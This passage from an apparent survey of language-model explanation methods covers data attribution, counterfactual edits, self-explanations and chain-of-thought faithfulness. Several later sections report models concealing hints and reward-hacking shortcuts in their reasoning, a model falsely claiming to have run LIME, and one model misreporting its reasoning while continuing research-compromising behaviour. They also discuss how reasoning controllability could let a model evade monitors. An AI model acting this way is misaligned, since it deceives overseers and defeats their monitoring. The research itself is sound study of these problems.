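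The last figure is the most surprising. Park and colleagues suggest that a model may combine facts from several texts or learn from a sentence's form. For example, it might answer that a person from Korea is "Korean" after reading that a person from Bulgaria is "Bulgarian". A model can therefore learn to give an answer from a text that doesn't support it.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites three studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the training data.

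### Finding the source of a fact

Some benchmarks plant the source of an answer in the training data and test whether a method can find it. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value, so the model could have learned them only from the planted documents. With one document per fact, TRAK found the right one about 90 per cent of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10 per cent of TRAK's top 50 results were right, while EK-FAC's score fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the question reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. BM25 did well throughout because the right documents shared distinctive words with the question.

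Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss function. The gradient of the standard loss, $-\log p$, contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the correct token. Once the model has learned a fact so well that $p = 0.99$, this factor is 0.01, so the token that states the fact contributes little to the gradient. Averaging over the whole document reduces its contribution further. They switched to $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, whose gradient lacks that factor, and averaged only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one setting, these changes raised the recall of the simplest method, which compares gradients, from 1 to 100 per cent.

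Strictly speaking, the new score no longer estimates the effect of reweighting an example, because training minimised the old loss. It still did better when Yu and colleagues tested it on Park and colleagues' benchmark by removing texts and retraining. The drop in accuracy rose from 30 to 46 per cent for EK-FAC with both changes, and from 8 to 40 per cent for TRAK with the new loss alone. TRAK's starting figure is far below the 34 per cent that Park and colleagues found, so the result evidently depends a lot on the set-up.

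Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested pretraining instead of fine-tuning. They trained GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contained a grammatical pattern or supported a fact. For questions that only the full model got right, they counted how many of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern or fact. The highest share was 86 per cent for quantifiers after "there are", as in "there are few cars", 35 per cent for facts and 30 per cent for reflexives such as "himself". The rankings behind these results used the difference between a sentence's influence on the right answer and on a wrong one, so the user had to know which was right.

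For facts, it is unclear how much of this is error. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top sentences named only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris but not France. The model may have learned from such sentences, since removing the supporting text reduced its accuracy on well-documented facts only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. But 22 per cent of the top sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to a scaling step that favours short texts.

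*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) looked for sentences that help a model learn a grammatical rule without containing an example of it. Removing the most influential ones reduced accuracy more than removing an equal number at random. Checking this by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) compared data attribution methods on three tasks: selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. No method was best on all three, and simpler baselines were sometimes competitive.

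### Matching the wording

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton et al., 2025) searches a model's training data for exact phrases from its answer. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. The largest was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace sorts every position in this text alphabetically by the words that follow, so it can look up a phrase much as a person finds a word in a dictionary. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur verbatim in the data, keeps those made of many or rare tokens, and shows up to ten documents containing each one. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds.

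If a model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the user can open a web page containing those words and judge whether it is reliable. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it. The model might have written the same sentence without that page, and a text that states the fact in other words would not appear among the matches, even if the model learned the fact from it.

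Exact matching is also easy to disrupt. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code leaves only short fragments to match, which many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first. In *DataDignity* (2026), looser text search often found the source when the prompt was straightforward, but could fail badly when the prompt was indirect or contained added noise.

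### Who can use these methods

| Method | What it estimates or finds | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | The effect of a little extra training on an example | Weights and training data |
| TRAK | The average effect of retraining on different data | Training data and, ideally, several trained models |
| MAGIC | The effect of repeating one training run on different data | Training data and the means to repeat the run exactly |
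| OLMoTrace | Where the answer's wording occurs | Training data |

Most developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot use any of these methods on the leading commercial models. Anyone can use OLMoTrace on the OLMo models through the institute's website. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model can trace the model's behaviour to the company's own data, but not to the original developer's data.

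Developers can run the methods internally, but outsiders then have to trust the results the developers choose to report. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports a desired claim about whose data mattered and ignore negative results from the others.

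## Counterfactual explanations: which change would have altered the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input that would have produced a different output. A rejected loan applicant, for example, usually wants to know what would have got the loan approved. Attribution scores can leave even the direction of that change unclear, and a list of influential training documents doesn't help. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving counterfactual explanations to people subject to automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have lent to the same person on £45,000.

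### Finding the smallest change

An income of ten million pounds would presumably also have secured the loan, but knowing that is useless to the applicant. The ideal counterfactual is therefore the closest input that gives the desired output:

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $f$ is the model, $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ measures the distance between two inputs.

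Suppose a bank adds an applicant's income in thousands of pounds to three times their years in their current job, and lends if the total is at least 60. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and five years in the job scores 45. Either an income of £45,000 or ten years in the job would raise the score to 60. Which change is smaller depends on $d$. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how much the feature typically varies between people, and adding up the results. If that deviation is £10,000 for income and two years for time in the job, the extra income counts as 1.5 and the extra years as 2.5, so the explanation cites income. If the deviation for time in the job were four years, the extra years would count as 1.25 and the explanation would cite them instead, even though the bank's rule had not changed.

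Wachter and colleagues find counterfactuals for a neural network with the same kind of optimiser that trains it, but they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input. They tested this on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With an unadjusted distance, the search tended to change the earlier grade average, sometimes to impossible values such as −1.6. With the adjusted distance, it changed the exam score and not the earlier grades. For the black students in the example, it also changed their race to white, which revealed that the predictions depended on race.

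### Why text is harder, and how early editors searched it

An optimiser can adjust a number such as income in small steps, but it can only change text by replacing whole tokens, and there are far too many possible replacements to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 5 million ways to replace one token in a 100-token review and about 12 trillion ways to replace two.

It is also unclear what counts as a small change. Adding the single word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and preserve it. The edited text should also be fluent, since ungrammatical text can change the answer by itself, as it can in deletion tests.

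Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, used a language model to generate the edits. They first trained this editor to fill gaps in a text given the text's label, such as "negative". To explain a classifier's answer, MiCE blanks out the words with the largest gradients, gives the editor the target label, and generates 15 versions. It uses binary search to find how much text it needs to blank out, and keeps the three most promising candidates for the next round. The search stops when the classifier's answer changes to the target label.

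MiCE flipped 91.5 to 100 per cent of answers on three tasks, changing 17 to 33 per cent of the words on average. Editing each film review took about 15 seconds, and a later round of edits took 180 runs of the classifier. The method needs gradients, so it doesn't work on a model that outsiders can only query.

In one case, MiCE flipped a classifier's prediction for a glowing film review from positive to negative by changing the rating from 7/10 to 4/10 and leaving all the praise in place. This suggested a general flaw, so Ross and colleagues checked 902 very short edits and found that MiCE replaced ratings much more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict. The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the rating and sometimes to ignore the rest of the review.

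MiCE can also answer Gunning's question "Why not something else?" for a particular alternative. When a model answers that a family will travel "by train", the edit that changes the answer to "on foot" may be quite different from the one that changes it to "by car".

Polyjuice (2021) used GPT-2 to write altered sentences, with codes for requesting a negation, an insertion or a deletion. It wrote them without using the model under study. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes how the user then obtained an explanation by keeping the sentences that changed that model's prediction most. Polyjuice also needed training on existing pairs of original and altered texts, and *TIGTEC* (2023) notes that such pairs do not exist for every task. Current language models can write such edits from a plain instruction, so a user can ask a model what would have changed its own answer.

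### Asking a model about itself

Researchers judge these self-generated counterfactuals mainly by validity and minimality. An edit is valid if the model gives a different answer to the edited input in a new conversation, where its earlier answer cannot influence the result. It is minimal if no smaller edit would change the answer. Checking validity takes one extra run, but checking minimality requires finding the smallest edit that works, which is infeasible for ordinary text.

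Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by using inputs with only two to four features. Seven models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could run a model on all of them and find the nearest one that flipped each answer. Excess distance measured how much farther the model's suggestion was from the original input than this nearest one, on a scale where 1 is the full span of the dataset.

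When asked only for a counterfactual, the models usually gave valid ones that changed the input much more than necessary. The counterfactuals from OpenAI's o3 were always valid, but their average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked what would have made a house expensive enough, o3 chose the largest house in the dataset 46 per cent of the time, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. That answer is correct, but the user learns almost nothing from it about the point at which o3's answer would change.

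When the prompt asked for the smallest possible change, the models often made edits too small to change their answer. Average validity on the income task fell from 97 to 36 per cent. The valid edits were very close to minimal, with o3's exceeding the minimum distance by only 0.01 to 0.02, but only around 40 per cent of o3's edits were valid. No model found the exact minimum more than 32 per cent of the time on any task. Invalid edits are worse than overly large ones, because a doctor who is told that a blood pressure of 110 would have changed the diagnosis may believe it when it is false.

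Mayne and colleagues ruled out some simple causes. The failures persisted with other distance measures and 20 rewordings of the request. A fuzzy decision boundary did not explain them, since 91 per cent of one Llama model's invalid edits stayed invalid across 50 rewordings of the income question. Poor arithmetic could not explain the strongest models' failures, because o3 always picked the closest of four inputs in a separate test. But in 30 samples of its chain of thought, a DeepSeek model never tried to predict its own answer to the edited input, and reasoned as if some other system would make the decision. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21 to 23 per cent. This is perhaps unsurprising, since standard training doesn't reward a model for predicting how it would respond in another conversation.

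The results are more encouraging for text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to make minimal edits that would flip their own answers. The table gives the percentage of edits that did so, averaged over three prompt styles.

| Task | Family | Smallest model (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) | Largest model (70 to 72 billion) |
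|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | Llama 3 | 4 | 89 |
| Judging film reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 12 | 87 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Llama 3 | 20 | 89 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Qwen 2.5 | 51 | 94 |

Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters.

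The choice of task probably explains much of the difference between the studies. A model can flip a negative review by replacing each criticism with praise, but no detail of a house shows exactly when its price would reach $1.5 million. In an example from the prompts, "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Replacing two of the three criticisms might have been enough. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit was to the original text, not to the smallest edit that would have worked, so their scores don't show whether an edit changed more than necessary. A model could also get a high flip rate just from having learned what positive reviews look like. A stricter test of self-knowledge would check whether a model's edits flip its own answers more often than they flip other models' answers.

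Under one of the three prompts, the model had to list the words behind its answer and then change only those. This prompt usually produced smaller edits that fell more often on words human annotators had marked as evidence. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that it made the explanations look better but made them less faithful. Their figures are more mixed, since the prompt raised the flip rate above the plain prompt's in 11 of 20 comparisons but lowered it on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models.

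Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested newer models, including ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on deciding whether two database records describe the same thing. A counterfactual might be that two camera records would match if "D850" in one were changed to "D750". When the models could change whole fields, average validity was 63 to 81 per cent for self-generated counterfactuals and 82 to 100 per cent for search methods. The best search method, CERTA, copies values from other records until the answer flips, so its counterfactuals are almost guaranteed to be valid.

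Searching for counterfactuals takes many model runs, but the model's own explanations can shorten the search. Teofili and colleagues ask the model under three different prompts which fields matter most, keep the ones it names most often, and search only those. Combined with CERTA, this kept validity at 100 per cent, and the hybrid approach reduced computation by up to a factor of ten. This seems a sensible use of self-explanations, since a bad suggestion wastes some computation but is tested before it reaches the user.

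They also asked the models how they had constructed their counterfactuals. Claude consistently said it first changed the conflicting field with the highest attribution score. Yet depending on the prompt, only 14 to 36 per cent of the fields it changed across the ten datasets were among those it had scored highest. Its account of its method therefore seems no more reliable than its counterfactuals.

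### What a flipped answer proves

If an edit reliably flips the answer while the rest of the input stays the same, that is causal evidence that the output is sensitive to the edit. This evidence doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the explanation convincing. Researchers use the same kind of evidence to check the reasons a model writes for its answers.

A counterfactual also handles redundancy better than leave-one-out. If "superb" and "wonderful" are each enough to make a review positive, a valid counterfactual has to change both.

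Like a removal score, a counterfactual explanation does not identify the process that produced the answer. Suppose one bank's model uses income to estimate whether an applicant can afford the repayments. Another bank's model has learned that high earners in its data are more often men, so it uses income to guess the applicant's sex and then favours men. If both models start approving applicants at an income of £45,000, they give the same counterfactual, and if they agree on every possible application, no changed input can distinguish them. An investigator would have to examine the models' internal workings, for instance by intervening on the activations that represent sex.

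Different edits can also flip the same answer, as with the applicant who needed either a higher income or more years in the job. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with human editors on 76 film reviews where both had flipped the classifier's answer. On average, MiCE also changed only about 30 per cent of the words that the people had changed. Both sets of edits are valid, but a user who sees just one may think the answer depended on those words alone. MiCE also cannot guarantee that every change in an edit was needed to flip the answer. A user can check for unnecessary changes by undoing them one at a time.

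### Contesting a decision

Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals don't describe a model's internal logic, but argue convincingly that a person contesting a decision may not need to know that logic. A loan applicant who learns that income made the difference can check whether the bank had the right figure without going through every record it holds. The applicant can also judge whether to reapply after a pay rise, provided the bank keeps the same model and the rise doesn't come with a change of job that counts against them. This explanation reveals little about how the bank's system works.

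European law now gives counterfactual explanations some support. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes a judgment about an Austrian phone company that refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data, and that handing over an algorithm would not be enough. It suggested that telling her the extent to which different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. But it also required a description of the "procedure and principles actually applied", which a single counterfactual may not provide.

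Whoever gives a counterfactual explanation has to run the changed input through the model first, to check that the answer changes. A bank that passes on a language model's untested claim could lead an applicant to earn another £5,000 when the extra income would not change the decision.

Even a tested counterfactual is poor evidence that a decision was fair. The bank could truthfully tell an applicant that a different income would have changed the decision, without the applicant knowing that a different race would have changed it too. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a system for racial bias. That assessment requires comparing the system's decisions across many people.

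## Explanations the model writes about itself

Most users of language models see explanations such as "I rejected the application because the applicant's work history is short." These self-explanations take a few dozen extra tokens and require no access to weights, probabilities or training data. They are much harder to check than a counterfactual, which a bank can test by running the changed application through the model.

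### Reasons after the answer and reasoning before it

Written justifications are older than chatbots. *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), by Park, Hendricks and colleagues, described a system built by the team that the University of California, Berkeley led in DARPA's programme. The system answered a question about an image, highlighted the relevant region and wrote a sentence justifying its answer. Asked whether a meal was healthy, it might answer "no" and add that the plate held a hot dog. It learned from justifications that people had written, so training pushed it towards the reasons a person would give, whether or not those reasons had produced its answer.

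People can ask a chatbot to justify an answer it has already given. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, began as a way to improve answers. In 2022, Google researchers showed that large models solved more multi-step problems when the examples in the prompt worked through the steps before giving the answer. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write such text at length before they answer.

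An explanation written after an answer cannot have helped produce it, so it is at best an accurate report of how the model reached the answer. A chain of thought can help produce the answer, but the model may also have computed the answer while processing the question and then written steps that lead to it. Many commercial products show users only a summary of the chain of thought, and the summary can introduce further errors.

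### Biased prompts and damaged reasoning

One way to detect an unfaithful chain of thought is to change the prompt in a way that sways the model's answer, then check whether its reasoning mentions the change. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, they arranged the worked examples in a multiple-choice prompt so that the right option was always "(A)", then added a new question with a different right answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often switched to "(A)" and wrote reasoning to support it, almost never mentioning the pattern. The researchers knew the pattern caused the switches because they had changed nothing else. Across 13 tasks, biases of this sort reduced accuracy by up to 36 percentage points.

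This test can show that an explanation omitted a cause, but not that the explanation is faithful, since a model could mention the pattern and still be wrong about everything else.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the model's written reasoning instead of the prompt. They cut it short, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, replaced the text with dots, or reworded it. Cutting or corrupting the reasoning often changed the answer on algebra word problems but hardly ever did on easy science questions. On most tasks, larger models depended less on what they had written. Rewording did not reduce accuracy, so the exact wording did not seem to contain hidden information.

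These results are harder to interpret than they look. If the answer stays the same when most of the reasoning is removed, it did not depend on that text, but the text may still describe steps that the model carried out internally. If the answer changes, it did depend on the text, but the model may use the words differently from how a reader would understand them.

Reasoning models also leave out influences on their answers, even though those answers often depend on long chains of thought. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to questions, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the file's metadata. When the hint led the model to switch to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. The study also trained models in settings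 where an illegitimate shortcut earned a high score. They learned to take it almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it in under 2 per cent of cases.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish the faults that such experiments can detect, though no single test detects them all. Planted hints expose reasoning that justifies an answer the model had already reached. Cutting or corrupting the text helps reveal reasoning that gives the model room to compute but doesn't describe the computation. Rewording the text can expose information hidden in the choice or order of words.

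Hints have also become less useful as models have improved, because when a model ignores a hint, researchers can't tell whether it would have admitted using it. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of reasoning faithfulness.

### Whether self-explanations help predict a model's behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a simulation test that does not depend on tricking the model. A second model, the predictor, sees a patient's details and the first model's diagnosis, and predicts what the first model will decide about a similar patient, with and without its explanation. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) divides the rise in accuracy, which is simulatability, by the largest rise possible:

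$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, NSG is 0.08 / 0.30, or about 0.27. The same eight-point rise from 0.90 would give an NSG of 0.80, because the explanation would have removed most of the remaining errors. An NSG of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative value means it made the predictor less accurate.

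The choice of similar patients matters because program-generated edits can produce impossible medical records, and inputs that differ too much from the original test something other than the explanation. In an example from an earlier study, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the answer, an observer needs to know the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight. Mayne and colleagues therefore took their counterfactuals from real datasets and allowed them to differ from the original in at most two features.

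They tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of inputs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Explanations raised the average accuracy of five predictors by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, an NSG of 11 to 37 per cent. Every model's explanations helped overall. They helped most on diabetes (average NSG 42.8 per cent) and least on the moral dilemmas (6.0 per cent).

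No explanation could have reached 100 per cent, because the models sometimes gave different answers to the same input. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always chose the model's most common answer would have reached 77.8 per cent, while the explanations reached 35.6 per cent. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0 and 34.9 per cent. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

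Larger models gave more informative explanations in the Qwen 3 family, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. Using chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users led to the same overall conclusion. The main experiment varied whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so its results don't isolate either kind of text.

### How much of the gain is self-knowledge

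A sensible explanation might help the predictor even if it had nothing to do with how the model decided. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models from each family.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
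| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations did better in every model family, and the differences are statistically significant. Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge. The Gemma models write no hidden reasoning they could have consulted, which supports this view.

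But explanations from an unrelated model gave 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit. The predictor apparently learned mostly why a capable model would give that answer, rather than anything specific to the model in question. Even the remaining advantage might not require a model to observe its own processing. A model's slightly unusual assumptions about which symptoms matter, for example, could shape both its diagnosis and its explanation. Comparing explanations with a model's activations tests this more directly.

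### When explanations mislead

After reading the explanation, the predictors were all wrong on 5 to 15 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call the explanations in these cases highly misleading. The rate was 15.1 per cent for Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model in its family, compared with 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2, 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

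In one of the moral dilemmas, a self-driving car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill four women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight again. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

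The sex of the victims does look like the real reason in this dilemma, although each model answered each version only once, so some individual reversals could be due to chance. The wider pattern doesn't suggest that the models were covering up a bias. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. The models seem to have had more trouble describing how they used complicated, relevant information than disclosing that they used sensitive information.

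### Self-explanations against search methods

Teofili and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in their study of record matching. The study covered counterfactuals as well as attribution scores that the models assigned to their own inputs. For instance, a language model comparing two camera records might give the model number a score of 0.8 and the sensor type 0.1.

To test the scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring fields first, in steps from 10 to 90 per cent of all fields, and measured how well the model could still match records. They measured faithfulness by the area under the resulting curve, where a smaller area means a more faithful explanation. The area was between 0.15 and 0.32 for self-explanations and below 0.1 for the post-hoc methods, which change parts of the records and rerun the model many times. Scoring individual words instead of whole fields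 gave nearly the same result.

The scores were also unstable. The researchers requested them with a plain prompt, a prompt that called for step-by-step reasoning and a prompt with ten worked examples, then compared each model's rankings of the fields across the prompts. The rank correlation was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, and it averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain the differences, since all the models ran at a temperature of 0. A model's rankings of whole fields also often bore almost no relation to rankings the researchers built from its scores for individual words.

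Asking the models how they had calculated the scores did not help. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and gave the formula, although it had made none of the repeated runs that LIME requires. In several replies, it admitted that its numbers were "illustrative placeholders" or came from a rule of thumb. Llama described different procedures for different records, including word similarity, alphabetical distance and a version of SHAP. Claude, by contrast, described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and stated that it had not run the full algorithm. The sample had only 20 replies per model, but a false claim to have run an algorithm is an unusually clear case of an unfaithful explanation.

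The scores can still guide a search, as they did for counterfactuals. Ellmer, the researchers' hybrid method, starts with the features that a model names most often under the three prompts (half of the fields, or five words) and adds more if their total score is too small. With CERTA, Ellmer's faithfulness score was on average within 0.01 of the full search's score. The risk is that Ellmer will not test a feature that the model relied on but never ranked highly. On these datasets, that seems to have happened too rarely to make much difference.

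### Why both results can hold

The two studies measured success against different standards. A positive NSG means that an explanation is better than no explanation, whereas Teofili and colleagues compared self-explanations with methods that may query the model hundreds of times. A self-explanation can easily have a positive NSG and still do worse than those methods.

The explanations also took different forms. Mayne and colleagues used prose, so the predictor could fill in gaps with common sense. If a model writes that high blood sugar suggested diabetes, the predictor can guess what the model will say about a patient with slightly lower blood sugar. The record-matching models had to give an exact number for every field, and models score badly on deletion tests if they rank the fields badly, even if they have named roughly the right ones. Identifying blood sugar as important is also much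 easier than identifying the exact level at which the diagnosis changes, which helps explain why models that write informative prose can fail to find the smallest change that would flip their answers.

The deletion test also somewhat favours the post-hoc methods. CERTA scores a field by how often changing it was necessary to flip the answer, which is close to what the test measures. I would still not dismiss the result, because someone correcting a database presumably wants to know which fields the answer depended on. But the gap would probably be smaller on a test that neither approach was designed around.

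*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison because it scored both kinds of explanation by how well they helped a predictor. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions, with both questions in a pair about the same Wikipedia passage. Three models answered one question, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to the other. For the post-hoc explanations, a removal method found the most influential sentence or word in the passage, and a fixed template stated it in plain English. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of answers predicted exactly.

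| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Reasons given after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Reasons given after the answer helped, which is consistent with the NSG results. They helped much less than a sentence found by removal, which is consistent with the record-matching results. Good writing did not account for the difference, since the gain was only about 2 points when a language model rewrote the removal results as a more fluent explanation.

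Chains of thought did best by a wide margin, but they probably reveal less about the model that wrote them than the table suggests. Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other models' answers, by 18.2 points on average, so about three-quarters of its 24-point gain was not specific to Llama. Much of the benefit may come from information about the passage. In one example, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the model had written in its chain of thought that the passage did not mention that office. The predictor can infer from this that the model will probably decline to answer, but learns little about why it answered the original question as it did.

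### What developers report about current models

Developers now discuss chains of thought mainly in terms of monitorability, which is how well someone reading the reasoning can detect misbehaviour. Monitorability is related to faithfulness but less demanding, because a chain of thought could leave out most of what led to an answer and still reveal that the model planned to cheat.

Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026 and found that none reported a set of tests covering all the ways reasoning can be unfaithful. Anthropic publishes scores for "unfaithful thinking" as part of an automated audit of its models' behaviour. The scores show that the problem persists but is becoming less common in more powerful models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, suggested that the model's reasoning was less faithful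 than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Google DeepMind does not systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports, though it has studied the subject in separate research. It described the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as legible and informative but harder to monitor than past models' reasoning.

These results can't be used to rank the three companies, because each uses its own tests and most of the tests are private. Even small differences in method can change a ranking. Automatic classifiers that judged the same chains of thought have disagreed about which model was most faithful.

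The decline was clearest for GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the model's system card described "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI found Astra could complete a much larger set of tasks with no chain of thought, which is one likely reason for the decrease. On such tasks, the written reasoning is optional, so the answer may not depend on it. News reports attributed this ability to a "looped" design that passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that.

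OpenAI found that Astra can also control its reasoning text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers measure this ability, known as controllability, because a model that can reshape its reasoning on request could also do so to evade a monitor. High controllability doesn't mean that a model is hiding anything, and to do so it would still have to complete the task while writing misleading steps. Anthropic found slightly higher controllability in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos Preview when using the most effective prompt. Google DeepMind found no increase from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon after accounting for the length of the reasoning.

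Training can make chains of thought less faithful even if nobody intends it. If the grader can see a model's reasoning, it may penalise the model for writing that it plans to cheat. The model can avoid the penalty by cheating without writing about it. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from the grader. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of its Mythos Preview model to the grader in about 8 per cent of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, argues that the error significantly reduces confidence in the model's reasoning as evidence of its intentions.

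A model can also misreport its own chain of thought. According to Natural 20, an AI newsletter, Anthropic examined cases in which Mythos Preview continued behaviour that compromised research. In 65 per cent of them, the output was unfaithful to the reasoning before it, compared with 5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. The 65 per cent figure covers only cases in which the model was already misbehaving, not ordinary answers. A user who sees only the final explanation can therefore be worse off than a monitor who reads the chain of thought.

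Outsiders can rarely make that comparison. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified researchers, evaluators and governments access to the unsummarised reasoning and relevant details of the model's design. They also want faithfulness scores from before and after the later stages of training, to show whether those stages made the reasoning less faithful. Developers have reasons to resist publishing the reasoning in full, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. But limited access is feasible. In a pilot assessment in early 2026, several developers gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to their internal models and raw chains of thought under agreed terms.

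## Readable units inside the model, found after training or built in

A chain of thought shows how a model reached its answer only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A researcher with access to the model's activations can look for the unwritten reasoning in them, but one long prompt can produce hundreds of millions of activations. Researchers usually look for units that a person can name, such as "wheel" or "praise". Some search for these units in a trained model, and others train models to have them from the start.

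### Naming units and removing concepts

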